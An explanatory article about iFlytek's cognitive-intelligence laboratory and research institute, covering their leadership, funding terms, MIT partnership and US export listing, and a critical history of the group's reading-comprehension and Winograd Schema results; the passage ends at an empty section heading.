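# iFlytek's State Key Laboratory of Cognitive Intelligence and iFlytek Research

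## The laboratory, the research institute and who runs them

iFlytek is a Chinese company that makes speech recognition, translation and other language software, along with devices that run it. Liu Qingfeng founded it in 1999 while still a doctoral student at the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) in Hefei, the city where the company has its headquarters. According to 科大讯飞's *2025年年度报告* (2026), the annual report for 2025 (科大讯飞 is iFlytek's Chinese name), it had 16,818 employees at the end of that year and revenue of 27.1 billion yuan, about a third of it from education.

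iFlytek has two research bodies. iFlytek Research is the company's own institute, equivalent to a corporate research department. iFlytek also hosts the State Key Laboratory of Cognitive Intelligence, which holds its title from the Chinese government. The two are easy to confuse, partly because the same person ran both at the start.

A State Key Laboratory is a research unit in one field. China's Ministry of Science and Technology approves it, and an existing institution, called the host, builds and runs it. Most hosts are universities or public research institutes, so the scientists have academic employers and public salaries. When the host is a company, separate ministry rules from 2012 apply, and the company usually supplies the staff and most of the money. A company also has to consider its shareholders, and when iFlytek won its laboratory, it told investors to expect the laboratory to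 help sales in the long run, though it could not yet predict a benefit for 2017.

### The approval of December 2017

That forecast comes from 科大讯飞's *关于公司获批建设“认知智能国家重点实验室”的公告* (2017), a stock exchange announcement of 18 December. The ministry had approved two company laboratories in a notice issued on 11 December, one for natural gas hydrates and one for cognitive intelligence.

iFlytek used the announcement to set out its view of AI, which has three stages: computational, perceptual and cognitive intelligence. It left the lower two undefined, but Hu Yu, an executive president of the company, explained them in an interview that Huawei published around 2018. Hu's example of computational intelligence is a program that plays the board game Go. Perceptual intelligence means seeing, hearing and feeling the surroundings. Cognitive intelligence, in the announcement, is the study and computer simulation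 of abilities that iFlytek takes to be peculiar to humans: natural language, the expression of knowledge, logical reasoning and learning on one's own. The hope is for a machine with something like human wisdom, perhaps one that can also build up and apply an expert's knowledge of a trade.

This definition is loose because it gives no test for when a machine has passed from perception to cognition, and iFlytek has changed which technologies it counts as cognitive. In 2017 it included image recognition. The glossary of 科大讯飞's *2022 年年度报告* (2023) puts image recognition under perception and explains cognition by listing services such as marking schoolwork, helping with diagnosis and translating. So when iFlytek called this China's first national laboratory for cognitive intelligence, it was claiming to be first in a field it had largely defined itself. In *China Unveils First National Key Laboratory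 for Cognitive Intelligence*, Tang (2017) called it the country's first AI laboratory, a much bigger claim than the company's.

The theoretical part of the research plan was to cover deep learning methods for "cognitive computing" and ways for machines to build up stores of knowledge automatically and reason with them. The practical part was to cover human-machine interaction, automatic assessment, help for judges in trials, and medicine. iFlytek said that demand from industry would guide the work and named education, the courts, medicine, cars, customer service and smart homes.

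Some of this already existed as products or pilots. Hu Yu told Huawei of a pilot in which court hearings ran 30 per cent shorter with speech recognition in place of a human reporter, and of a test in Jiangsu province in which two AI systems marked Chinese essays from the college entrance examination. The two systems agreed with each other 92.82 per cent of the time, more often than two teachers usually do. (Agreement between two machines is a measure of consistency. They could agree and both be wrong.)

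### Super Brain and the contest wins

The laboratory grew out of Super Brain, a programme that iFlytek launched in 2014, led by Hu Yu. One of its aims was to take machines from hearing, talking and recognising to understanding and thinking. Hu described a loop in which the system learns from people's use of real products, the products improve, more people use them, and more data comes in. iFlytek also looked to neuroscience for ideas about how to compute. In 2022 the company started a successor, Super Brain 2030, which it describes as a path to self-improving systems and companion robots for the home.

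iFlytek devoted a good part of the 2017 announcement to contest results that showed what Super Brain had achieved. The company had come first in the 2016 Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense; in a 2016 US National Institute of Standards and Technology contest on extracting knowledge from text; and in 2017 on SQuAD, a reading test. It had also won contests on lung scans and street scenes, and translation contests in 2014 and 2015.

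The ministry approved the laboratory on 11 December 2017, after these wins, so the credit for them belongs to iFlytek Research and its university partners. The SQuAD result, for example, came from HFL, the institute's joint laboratory with Harbin Institute of Technology. The wins seem to have been grounds for the approval.

Even after 2017, it is hard to tell which results are the laboratory's. 科大讯飞 lists 16 wins in international AI contests for 2022 but names the laboratory as the winner of only one, an August contest in answering questions from a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts). It either credits the other 15 to the company or does not name a winner.

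A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with an agreed way of scoring, so that people can compare different systems. A leaderboard is the public ranking of the scores, and it changes whenever somebody submits a better system. "First on SQuAD" therefore needs a date, and it helps to know the margin, who else had entered and whether the organisers kept the test answers secret. If they didn't, developers can tune a system to the answers, even without meaning to. Even with these details, a first place shows only that one system got more of those particular items right than its rivals had by that day.

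### Who has led them

Tang names the laboratory's first leaders. Liu Qingfeng, founder and chairman of iFlytek, headed the administrative committee, and Li Deyi, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, headed the academic board. Hu Guoping became the laboratory's director while also president of iFlytek Research. The two posts with managerial power therefore went to people from iFlytek, since an academic board is normally advisory.

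According to MIT News' *CSAIL launches new five-year collaboration with iFlyTek*, Shipeng Li was co-president of iFlytek Research in June 2018, which suggests that Hu Guoping was sharing the job by then. An undated profile, Innovators Under 35's *Cong Liu*, lists Liu Cong as vice president of the institute. Liu had worked on speech recognition at iFlytek since he was an undergraduate at USTC. He was director of the institute and a vice president of the company by 15 November 2023, when Zhou (2023) published an interview with him for Sina Technology, *Dialogue with iFLYTEK Liu Cong*.

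A student guide from the same year, *BDAA\认知智能全国重点实验室*, still lists Hu Guoping as head of the institute. The handover may have happened in mid-2023, but it seems at least as likely that the students copied an old title, and a journalist who had just spoken to Liu Cong is the better source.

It is uncertain whether Liu Cong still heads the institute in 2026, or whether Hu Guoping still directs the laboratory. The latest firm date for Liu Cong in his post is November 2023, and for Hu Guoping it is December 2017, when the post was new. The 2025 annual report's list of directors and senior managers includes Liu Qingfeng as chairman and Wu Xiaoru as president, but neither Liu Cong nor Hu Guoping. This does not mean that either has left, because the list covers only the board and a handful of top officers.

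Some less senior staff also hold posts at both iFlytek and the laboratory. Liu Bangqi is dean of iFlytek's institute for educational technology and director of the laboratory's research centre for intelligent education, according to an undated Beijing Normal University profile, *Bangqi Liu*.

### The reorganisation with USTC

China has since been turning its State Key Laboratories into National Key Laboratories. In the Chinese name, 国家 ("state") becomes 全国 ("nationwide"), but many people, including iFlytek, still use the old name in English.

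The laboratory had become a National Key Laboratory by April 2023, when iFlytek's report on 2022 described it as one of the first "benchmark" laboratories of that kind (标杆, meaning a model for others to follow). It probably gained the new status in 2022. According to the student guide, USTC and iFlytek built the laboratory jointly, and it was among the first 20. iFlytek's description supports "among the first", but the number and USTC's involvement come from the guide.

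Even so, USTC's involvement looks substantial. The guide lists ten of its academics as members, led by Chen Enhong, a professor who works on machine learning and data mining, and also lists Hu Guoping as an adjunct professor. 科大讯飞 names Liu Qingfeng and USTC's asset management company as the parties who together control iFlytek, so the university has a financial interest in the laboratory's host and may be less likely to act as a counterweight to it.

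### Who pays outside researchers, and on what terms

The laboratory also funds outsiders through what it calls open projects. 认知智能全国重点实验室 (2023), the laboratory under its current Chinese name, issued a blank contract for these projects in May 2023. The work plan at the front names the laboratory as the funder, but the legal terms at the back name iFlytek, the listed company. The company's legal representative signs beside the head of the laboratory.

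iFlytek pays in three instalments, the last of them after the project closes, and the researcher's institution sends back an invoice for "technical services". Both sides own the results, but with very unequal rights. The researchers may use them only for research. iFlytek may use them, profit from them and license them to others, and its name must be on any patent. If the researchers sell or license the results themselves, they owe iFlytek the proceeds, the whole grant, and a penalty worth 20 per cent of the grant.

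None of this lets the company control what researchers conclude. The contract calls for papers or other results, such as patents, and has no clause that lets iFlytek veto a paper. It forbids researchers to reveal the company's trade secrets, or even the existence of the contract, without written consent, even though every paper must acknowledge the grant.

The conditions are tighter in education. In its call for 2026, 认知智能全国重点实验室 (2026) requires every project to build on iFlytek's education products or services. Three special topics carry 50,000 yuan each:

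- how school districts and head teachers can make use of digital systems;
- a scheme of tags for senior secondary mathematics questions, as groundwork for software that writes new ones;
- a scheme for diagnosing why pupils of all ages get mathematics questions wrong.

Every fully funded project must produce something that iFlytek can use in products it has chosen. For the error-diagnosis project, that product is probably iFlytek's homework-marking machine, which the company already advertises as having more than 4,000 labels for causes of error. The funding is tiny for a company that spent nearly a fifth of its revenue on research and development in 2025.

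How much iFlytek's funding affects independence depends on the research question. iFlytek has good reason to want an honest answer about a scheme for tagging mathematics problems, because a bad scheme would make a bad product. But the call also invites studies of how AI affects pupils' learning, again using iFlytek's products as the case. iFlytek sells those products and would gain from a favourable finding. Such a finding might be correct, but it deserves the same caution as a drug trial funded by the manufacturer, at least until someone without a stake replicates it.

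A companion list from 认知智能全国重点实验室 (2026) names 22 institutions that may apply for the more prestigious "key" topics, including Peking and Tsinghua universities. Any research body in the field may apply for the general ones. Six of the 22 have a visible tie to the company or the laboratory. One is USTC. Another is the Anhui Institute of Information Technology, whose council chair, Nie Xiaolin, is a director and vice president of iFlytek. The other four are Northwest, Anhui, Northeast and Capital Normal universities, where Liu Bangqi has posts, according to the Beijing Normal University profile. Determining whether such ties affect who gets the money would require the names of the winners and the reviewers.

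### MIT and the Entity List

iFlytek's best-known foreign partnership was an agreement between MIT and the company, with iFlytek Research at the table. In June 2018 MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL) signed up for five years of joint research. MIT News named three professors who would take part. Randall Davis was to work on interfaces for health care, and Jim Glass on unsupervised speech processing, in which a system learns from recordings without human labels. Joshua Tenenbaum would try to build more human-like AI with ideas from child development, neuroscience and probabilistic programming. Tenenbaum's project was arguably closer to "cognitive intelligence", as iFlytek defines it, than several of the contests in the 2017 announcement.

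In October 2019 the US government put iFlytek on the Entity List, which means that American suppliers need a licence to export to it. The government accused iFlytek of letting its technology be used for mass surveillance and human rights abuses in Xinjiang, the region of north-west China where most Uyghurs live. Human Rights Watch had already raised concerns about the company's police work in 2017, when it reported that the Chinese authorities had collected tens of thousands of voice samples for use with an iFlytek system that identifies people by their voices.

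MIT ended the agreement in 2020, about three years early, amid concern over the treatment of Uyghurs. The listing alone probably did not force MIT to end it, because export rules limit what an American institution may send to a listed company but do not in themselves stop it from taking the company's research money.

iFlytek has answered the listing, in its reports to shareholders, as a matter of technology and supply. In the report for 2022, 科大讯飞 pointed to dozens of contest wins since October 2019 as a sign of its growing influence. It also admitted to costs. On 7 October 2022 came what it called renewed "extreme pressure" from the United States, and the changes it then had to make, from its supply chain to its contracts, slowed new orders. By the report for 2025 科大讯飞 was writing that the United States had listed it twice, a count that presumably includes the measures of 2022, and that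 its research and development platforms had gradually become independent of foreign technology. These answers bear on whether iFlytek can carry on without American suppliers. They do not address what the police in Xinjiang did with its products, which was the reason for the listing.

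## Reading comprehension: the attention-over-attention reader and its tests

Much of iFlytek's early reputation in cognitive intelligence came from HFL, its joint laboratory with Harbin Institute of Technology. HFL worked mainly on machine reading comprehension, the task of answering questions about a given passage. Its other subjects were the scoring of Chinese, legal work and social computing, according to an undated Harbin Institute of Technology news page, *Gorgeous! HFL Won Complete Victory in the 5th Chinese Grammatical Error Diagnosis*. The aim the page gives for HFL is much like Super Brain's.

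Yiming Cui is the first author of most of the HFL papers discussed below. The co-authors include Ting Liu and Wanxiang Che of the Harbin institute, and Shijin Wang and Guoping Hu of iFlytek. (Guoping Hu is Hu Guoping, who became the laboratory's director; the papers put given names first.) In 2016 the iFlytek authors gave their address as iFlytek Research. From 2018 they gave it as "State Key Laboratory of Cognitive Intelligence, iFLYTEK Research", as if the two were one place. The later papers can therefore count as the laboratory's work, though largely the same people were doing this work before the laboratory existed.

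### Two kinds of question

The early work used fill-in-the-blank questions. For a story about Mary lending Tom her bicycle, the question might be "The bicycle belongs to ____", and the answer is a single word from the story, "Mary". Neural networks need many examples to learn from, and a computer can produce such questions in bulk, for example by blanking out a name in the summary of a news article.

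In span extraction, a person writes the question and the answer is one or more consecutive words in the passage. In one passage from SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, two uncles pay for Nikola Tesla to leave Gospić for Prague in January 1880. The question is which city Tesla moved to in 1880, and the answer is "Prague". Other answers are several words long, so a system has to find both where the answer starts and where it ends.

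Span tests have two scores. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to one a person gave. F1 gives credit for overlap by combining the share of the system's words that are right with the share of the right words that it found. If the correct answer is "Prague", a system that answers "city of Prague" scores zero on exact match but 50 per cent on F1, because it found the whole answer but only one of its three words is right.

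### How the attention-over-attention reader works

In a neural network, attention is a set of weights that add up to one and determine how much each word contributes to a result. *Consensus Attention-based Neural Networks for Chinese Reading Comprehension* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2016) described HFL's first reader, which worked out a separate set of weights over the document for each word of the question. It then merged the sets by a fixed rule, such as taking the average. *Attention-over-Attention Neural Networks for Reading Comprehension* (Cui, Chen and colleagues, 2016), from the same month, replaced the fixed rule with a second round of attention, hence the name.

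The reader first turns every word into a vector, a list of numbers. Two networks, one for the document and one for the query (the sentence with the blank), run through the text in both directions and adjust each vector to reflect the words around it. The rest is simple arithmetic:

1. Score every document word against every query word by taking the dot product of their vectors, M(i, j) = h_doc(i) · h_query(j). The scores form a grid, with a row for each document word and a column for each query word.
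2. Apply a softmax down each column. A softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results add up to one. Each column now holds the attention over the document for one query word.
3. Go back to the original scores, apply a softmax along each row, and average the rows. This gives each query word a weight.
4. Multiply each column from step 2 by the weight of its query word, and add the columns together. Each position in the document now has one score.
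5. Where a word occurs more than once, add up the scores of its positions. The word with the highest total is the answer.

Take a document of three words, "Mary, Tom, Mary", and a query of two words.

| Document word | Exponentiated scores | Softmax down columns | Softmax along rows | Position score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | 2, 1 | 0.50, 0.20 | 0.67, 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Tom | 1, 3 | 0.25, 0.60 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.43 |
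| Mary | 1, 1 | 0.25, 0.20 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.22 |

Averaging the rows gives the query words weights of about 0.47 and 0.53. The first position then scores 0.47 × 0.50 + 0.53 × 0.20, or 0.34. "Tom" has the highest score of any single position, but the two occurrences of "Mary" add up to 0.57 before rounding, so the answer is "Mary".

A plain average of the columns would have given Mary almost the same total, 0.575. The extra round of attention matters only when some query words should count much more than others, as a name usually should compared with "the".

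Step 5 favours words that occur often, which suits the test material. In one of Cui and colleagues' sets, the right answer was the most frequent candidate in over 40 per cent of the questions (1,071 of 2,500), and the reader did well on those.

### What it scored

The paper has results on three sets of fill-in-the-blank questions. One consists of about 380,000 training questions from CNN news stories, with codes in place of names so that a system cannot answer from general knowledge. The other two come from the Children's Book Test, in which a system reads 20 sentences of a story and fills a gap in the 21st from ten candidates. The missing word is a name in one set and a common noun in the other. These are the percentages of correct answers on the test questions:

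| System | CNN | Names | Common nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| HFL's earlier reader | 70.0 | 69.2 | 65.7 |
| Iterative Attention | 73.3 | 68.6 | 69.2 |
| EpiReader | 74.0 | 69.7 | 67.4 |
| Attention-over-attention | 74.4 | 72.0 | 69.4 |
| The same, with re-ranking | – | 74.0 | 73.1 |
| People | – | 81.6 | 81.6 |

Cui and colleagues wrote that the reader beat earlier systems "by a large margin". That is fair for names, where it led the best rival by 2.3 points. On common nouns they reported a gain of 2.0 points over EpiReader, but the lead over Iterative Attention, a stronger rival, was 0.2 points, or five questions out of 2,500. On CNN the lead was 0.4 points.

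The better evidence for the idea itself is the comparison with HFL's own earlier reader, which merged its columns by a fixed rule. The new one did better by 4.4 points on CNN, 2.8 on names and 3.7 on common nouns, and the second round of attention needed no extra trainable weights. (For CNN the text of the paper has a gain of 3.7, which does not fit the scores in its table.)

Re-ranking is a separate step, in which the system puts each of its five best candidates into the blank and uses three simple statistical language models to score how natural the sentence is. This added 3.7 points on common nouns, far more than the reader's own lead over its best rival. The gain also suggests that many of these questions depend on which word sounds right in the gap. The researchers seem to have had a similar worry, because they ended by asking whether such networks really comprehend the document or only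 act as a language model of it. They planned to move on to questions that need reasoning over several sentences.

### First place on SQuAD, July 2017

SQuAD looked like a harder test. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues presented more than 100,000 questions that paid online workers had written about Wikipedia articles. Their baseline system scored an F1 of 51.0, while people scored 86.8. The organisers kept the test answers secret, so developers sent in their systems and Stanford ran them.

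On 25 July 2017 HFL entered an ensemble called the Interactive AoA Reader. According to the leaderboard of Stanford University, it scored 77.845 on exact match and 85.297 on F1. This is the first place that 科大讯飞 cited when it announced the laboratory that December. The human scores on the board are 82.304 and 91.221, so the best system in the world was still about six points of F1 short of people. (The human F1 is more than four points above the 2016 figure. "Human performance" on such a test depends a good deal on how the organisers collect and count people's answers.)

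The lead was small. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017), from the same month, put the best F1 at 84.7, which would make HFL's margin about 0.6. The lead also depended on the ensemble, in which several trained models pool their answers. HFL's single model scored 73.639 and 81.931, below a single model that Salesforce Research had entered two weeks earlier. Pooling was normal and allowed, but it makes the first place weaker evidence for HFL's design. The 2016 reader picks single words, so it could not have entered unchanged, and HFL's leaderboard entry has no link to a paper that explains the changes.

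First place on the leaderboard changed hands quickly. Earlier in 2017, *Gated Self-Matching Networks for Reading Comprehension and Question Answering* described a system that led with an exact match score of 75.9. HFL returned to first place in October with 79.083 on exact match and 86.450 on F1. Harbin Institute of Technology counts January 2018 as HFL's third first place, but HFL was clearly ahead only on F1. Its ensemble scored 82.482 on exact match and 89.281 on F1, and Microsoft had already reached 82.650 on exact match.

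Headlines that month claimed that machines could read better than people. Feldman (2018), in *AI Software Outperforms Humans on Reading Comprehension Test*, reported that Microsoft and Alibaba had passed the human exact-match score of 82.304. HFL also passed it, on 22 January. All three still scored below humans on F1. The human exact-match score is easier to beat than the human F1 score because exact match penalises people who understand the passage but end their answer a word earlier or later than the reference answer.

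### The distracting sentences

Jia and Liang tested whether systems with high SQuAD scores understood what they read. They took a passage, added a final sentence that was worded much like the question but irrelevant to the answer, and asked the same question again.

In one of their passages, John Elway led the Broncos to victory in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. Asked which quarterback was 38 in that game, a leading system of the time correctly answered "John Elway". When they added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the passage, the system changed its answer to "Jeff Dean".

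They made the sentences in four steps. A program changed names, numbers and key words in the question, so that the new sentence would not answer the original. It then chose a false answer of the same type as the true one, such as a different person if the answer was a person. Next, it combined the altered question and false answer into a statement. Finally, online workers corrected the grammar and threw out any sentence that contradicted the true answer. For each question, the experimenters kept the approved sentence that lowered the system's score most.

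On a sample of 1,000 questions, the average F1 of sixteen published systems fell from 75.4 to 36.4. Human scores also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, but much of that drop came from careless mistakes, because each question was scored on the worst result from up to five versions. When the added sentence was instead chosen at random from the approved ones, people lost only 3.4 points, while even the most robust system lost more than 20. In 96.6 per cent of their errors, the four systems that Jia and Liang studied most closely took their answer from the added sentence.

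HFL's reader was not among the sixteen systems tested. The most closely related one was jNet, from USTC and two Canadian institutions, whose authors include an S. Wei, probably the Si Wei who co-wrote the attention-over-attention paper. Its score fell from 78.6 to 37.9. HFL's reader would probably have done worse on this test too, because it also matches document words to query words, and the added sentences contain many good matches. But the Mnemonic Reader systems held up about six points better than the rest, so design made some difference, and HFL's exact loss can't be inferred from the other systems' results.

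Jia and Liang trained one system on passages with distracting sentences, and its F1 on such passages rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the extra sentence to the start of the passage and used different false answers, the retrained system scored 39.2, hardly better than the original's 34.3. It seems to have learned to ignore the last sentence and a particular set of false answers. Models also do worse on new kinds of text without any distracting sentences added. On new SQuAD-style questions about Reddit posts and Amazon reviews, people lost about three points of F1 and models lost far more.

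In 2018 Stanford released SQuAD 2.0, with Jia among its main authors. It adds more than 50,000 questions that the passage does not answer, written to resemble answerable ones, and a system must detect these and abstain. This partly addresses the same weakness, since a system that picks the best-matching phrase will answer questions it should not.

On 20 March 2019, HFL entered an ensemble on the SQuAD 2.0 leaderboard that combined attention-over-attention with BERT, a language model from Google. It scored 87.147 on exact match and 89.474 on F1. Synced's *iFLYTEK & HIT Reading Comprehension Model Betters Humans, Tops SQuAD2.0 Leaderboard* (2019) correctly reported that the ensemble had outperformed people on both measures, but the margin on F1 was only 0.022 points. By then most of the leading entries were built on BERT, and the leaderboard score does not measure how much HFL's own work added.

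The group later worked on robustness directly. The ACL Anthology, an online archive of language-technology papers, lists a 2021 paper under *Yiming Cui* on benchmarking the robustness of reading models. It also lists a paper from that year under *Guoping Hu* that applies adversarial training, which exposes a model to altered inputs while it learns.

### A Chinese test with a hard corner

Most reading tests were in English, and HFL did a lot to add Chinese ones. Its 2016 paper on consensus attention came with fill-in-the-blank questions from the *People's Daily* and children's fairy tales. Cui, Liu and colleagues added another set in *Dataset for the First Evaluation on Chinese Machine Reading Comprehension* (2017) and ran a public contest on it. The most influential set was CMRC 2018, a Chinese counterpart to SQuAD, which Cui, Liu and colleagues presented in *A Span-Extraction Dataset for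 Chinese Machine Reading Comprehension* (2018).

CMRC 2018 has 19,071 questions on passages from Chinese Wikipedia: 10,321 for training, 3,351 for development, 4,895 for testing and 504 in a "challenge" set. Annotators threw out passages in classical Chinese or full of technical terms. They wrote at most five questions on each remaining passage and avoided copying its wording. Two more people answered each development, test and challenge question without seeing the first answer. As with SQuAD, the organisers did not release the test and challenge answers.

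The challenge set addresses the doubt from 2016. A short answer must depend on more than one sentence. If the answer is a name or a date, the passage must contain at least one other of the same kind, so that a system cannot succeed by picking the only candidate. One passage summarises a Sherlock Holmes story, "The Yellow Face", in which Mrs Munro starts slipping out to a neighbour's house. The question is why she has become so strange. The answer is that her daughter by her first husband, who was black, is living there, and she fears that Mr Munro will reject the child.

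The best contest entry, Z-Reader, had an F1 of 88.1 on the ordinary test and 37.4 on the challenge set, while people scored 97.9 and 95.2. The gap between Z-Reader and people was about ten points on the ordinary test and nearly 58 on the challenge set, even though both used passages from the same encyclopaedia and questions from the same team.

The human scores measure how well the annotators agreed with one another, so they deserve some caution. In the Holmes example, all three annotators chose slightly different stretches of text, so each would have failed on exact match. But no plausible correction to the human scores would close a gap of that size.

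### Whole-word masking and MacBERT

During pre-training, a program hides about 15 per cent of the text and BERT learns to predict what is missing. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it a little more on a particular task.

Google's Chinese version of BERT hid single characters, although most Chinese words have two or more. If the program hides only 预 in 预测 ("predict"), the remaining 测 is a strong clue and the model learns little. In *Pre-Training with Whole Word Masking for Chinese BERT* (2019), Cui, Che and colleagues used software from the Harbin institute to find word boundaries, and hid whole words. They changed nothing else about the masking, and described the result as a patch for BERT rather than a new model.

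Cui, Che and colleagues (2020) introduced MacBERT in *Revisiting Pre-trained Models for Chinese Natural Language Processing*. Ordinary BERT is trained to predict hidden words, which are replaced with a special symbol that never appears in the real text the model later processes. MacBERT uses similar words as replacements instead, and learns to correct them. It also hides runs of up to four words, and learns to tell whether two consecutive sentences are in the right order.

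These are the scores on CMRC 2018, each an average of ten runs except the human ones:

| Model | Test exact match | Test F1 | Challenge exact match | Challenge F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Chinese BERT | 68.7 | 86.3 | 17.0 | 41.3 |
| With whole-word masking | 69.1 | 86.7 | 19.3 | 43.9 |
| The same, with more text | 70.0 | 87.0 | 20.0 | 44.6 |
| Large RoBERTa version | 72.4 | 90.0 | 30.1 | 57.5 |
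| Large MacBERT | 73.2 | 90.1 | 29.6 | 57.6 |
| People | 92.4 | 97.9 | 90.4 | 95.2 |

Whole-word masking raised the score by 0.4 points on the ordinary test and F1 by 2.6 points on the challenge set. Part of that gain may come from extra training, since the group trained Google's finished model for another 200,000 steps and did not give a second copy the same training with single characters masked. The large RoBERTa version (RoBERTa is Facebook's improved recipe for BERT) has many more parameters, and it raised scores far more than the change in masking did.

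Dai, Li and colleagues at Tencent and Fudan University made a cleaner comparison in *Is Whole Word Masking Always Better for Chinese BERT?* (2022). They trained one model with single characters hidden, one with whole words hidden and one with both. After fine-tuning on sentence-level tasks, the three performed comparably. Whole-word masking is therefore not a general improvement, though HFL's gain on the challenge set may still be real, since reading a long passage is a different kind of task.

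MacBERT's advantage is also modest. Its best runs averaged 87.18 over eight Chinese tasks, against 86.79 for the large RoBERTa version, and about half of the difference comes from a single reading test in traditional characters. In a side experiment, Cui and colleagues filled the gaps with random words instead of the special symbol and were surprised to find that this alone improved the reading scores. The result supports their view that the symbol does harm.

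The group trained these models on Google's chips, with computing time from a Google research programme. The MacBERT paper came out in April 2020, six months after the United States put iFlytek on the Entity List, though the training may have taken place earlier.

### Where the tests stand now

SQuAD is now a historical test, and its scores can no longer distinguish one strong language model from another. By mid-2021 the best F1 was 95.7 on the first version and 93.2 on the second, both well above the human scores. HFL's winning entry of July 2017 has dropped to 28th. The leaderboard's latest entries are from September 2023, and its code was last changed that October, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Visually Explore the Stanford Question Answering Dataset*.

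The Chinese resources were of more lasting use than the SQuAD wins. *CLUE* (2020), a collection of Chinese language tests, included CMRC 2018, and *ExpMRC* (2021) drew on both CMRC 2018 and SQuAD to test whether systems can explain their answers. HFL released its Chinese models for anyone to use, and *Background-aware Multi-source Fusion Financial Trend Forecasting Mechanism* (2024) still used one of them, MacBERT, in its forecasting system.

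## Tests of common sense, medicine and university entrance

Between 2015 and 2018 iFlytek and its partners also worked on three tests that require knowledge not given in the question: a contest in interpreting pronouns, China's written examination for doctors, and the university entrance examination. In a reading test such as SQuAD, by contrast, the answer is in the passage. All three projects began before the ministry approved the laboratory, and university groups did much of the work.

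### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", readers see at once that "it" is the trophy. If the last word is changed to "small", "it" is the suitcase. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed pairs of sentences like these as a replacement for the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. The pairs are called Winograd schemas, after an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis.

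The sentences are paired to prevent shortcuts. A rule such as "choose the nearest noun" gets one sentence of each pair right and the other wrong, so it does no better than guessing. Levesque also ruled out pairs that word association could solve. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a racing car that zooms past a school bus because it is going so fast. "Racecar" and "fast" often occur together, so a program could work out that "it" means the car without knowing anything about overtaking.

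Good schemas are hard to write, and Ernest Davis, who wrote most of them, produced about three an hour. The organisers of the 2016 contest therefore saved them for a second round. The first round used an easier kind of problem, sentences from books and newspapers that had an ambiguous pronoun but no twin sentence. In one, a donkey wishes that a wart on its hind leg would disappear, "and it did". The system has to decide whether "it" refers to the wart, the donkey or the leg. Because some problems, like this one, have three or more candidates, guessing gets about 45 per cent right instead of 50.

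The contest took place at IJCAI, a large AI conference, in July 2016, with money from the American speech technology company Nuance. Under the rules on the website Commonsense Reasoning, an entrant needed 90 per cent in the first round to reach the second, and more than 65 per cent to win even one of the small prizes. Four entrants submitted six systems. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, in *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16*, reported these results on the 60 problems:

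| Entrant | Correct, as run | Correct, with repaired input |
|---|---|---|
| Quan Liu, system 1 | 28 | 29 |
| Quan Liu, system 2 | 29 | 35 |
| Quan Liu, system 3 | 27 | 35 |
| Nicos Isaak | 29 | – |
| Patrick Dhondt | 27 | – |
| Denis Robert | 19 | – |

The second column gives corrected scores, because unexpected punctuation in the input file had caused Liu's systems to mishandle a handful of questions. *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, a later summary by the organisers Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, gives the corrected score of 58 per cent as the highest in the contest. Nobody qualified for the second round, so it never took place, and nobody won a prize.

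iFlytek cited this first place when it announced the laboratory. In the contest, Liu and Isaak tied at 29, two more than the expected score from guessing. Liu's repaired score of 35 is better evidence, but a guesser would do that well in about one of every 40 attempts, and Liu made three. People found the problems easy. *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016* (Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, 2016) reports that 21 volunteers gave the intended answer 91 per cent of the time on a larger pool of questions, from which the organisers then kept the clearest for the contest.

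The organisers listed Liu under USTC and did not mention iFlytek. *Commonsense Knowledge Enhanced Embeddings for Solving Pronoun Disambiguation Problems* (2016), the paper on the method by Liu, Jiang and colleagues, shows the company's involvement. Si Wei and Yu Hu, two of its six authors, listed iFlytek Research as an affiliation, and Yu Hu also listed USTC. Yu Hu is almost certainly Hu Yu, who led Super Brain. The other four were at USTC and two Canadian institutions.

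### Word vectors with some knowledge added

Liu's group had no training data for this kind of problem, so they put the common sense into the word vectors instead. The method has five steps:

1. Begin with skip-gram, a standard way to learn word vectors. It adjusts each word's vector until it is good at predicting the words up to five places away. Words that occur in similar surroundings end up with similar vectors, which is a problem for "happy" and "sad".
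2. Turn databases of knowledge into inequalities. WordNet, a kind of machine-readable thesaurus, yields sim(happy, glad) > sim(happy, sad), where "sim" is the similarity of two vectors. ConceptNet, a network of everyday facts, links "learn" to "knowledge", so those two must be more alike than "learn" and some unlinked word. CauseCom, a list of causes and effects taken from text, links "win" to "happy". The three databases gave about 1.76 million inequalities.
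3. Train on the text and the inequalities together. The quantity to maximise is Q − βD. Q measures how well the vectors predict neighbouring words. D adds up, over all the inequalities, max(0, the similarity that should be smaller − the one that should be larger). An inequality that holds costs nothing, and one that fails costs more the further off it is. The group set β to 0.01.
4. Describe the pronoun, and each noun it might refer to, by the words on either side. The nearest word has a weight of 1, the next 0.7, the next 0.49 and so on.
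5. Pick the noun whose surroundings best match the pronoun's. One version just compares the vectors. Another uses a small neural network, trained on about 307,000 pairs of expressions from texts in which people had marked what refers to what.

The contest entry used the neural network, with a small part of CauseCom and less text than the later experiments. Afterwards the group averaged the two versions of step 5 and trained on a billion words of Wikipedia. This system solved 32 of the 60 problems without the knowledge databases and 40, or 66.7 per cent, with all three. Each database also helped on its own in every set-up they tried, which supports the idea better than the contest result does. The 66.7 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because it was the best of 30 combinations tested on the same 60 problems.

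The vectors may also contain little common sense. Nothing in them represents the fact that an object must be smaller than its container, which is needed to resolve the trophy sentence. Kocijan and colleagues list Liu's approach at 52.8 per cent on 273 sentences from true Winograd schemas, where guessing gives 50. If Liu had reached the second round, the system would probably have done about as well as guessing.

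### How language models passed the test

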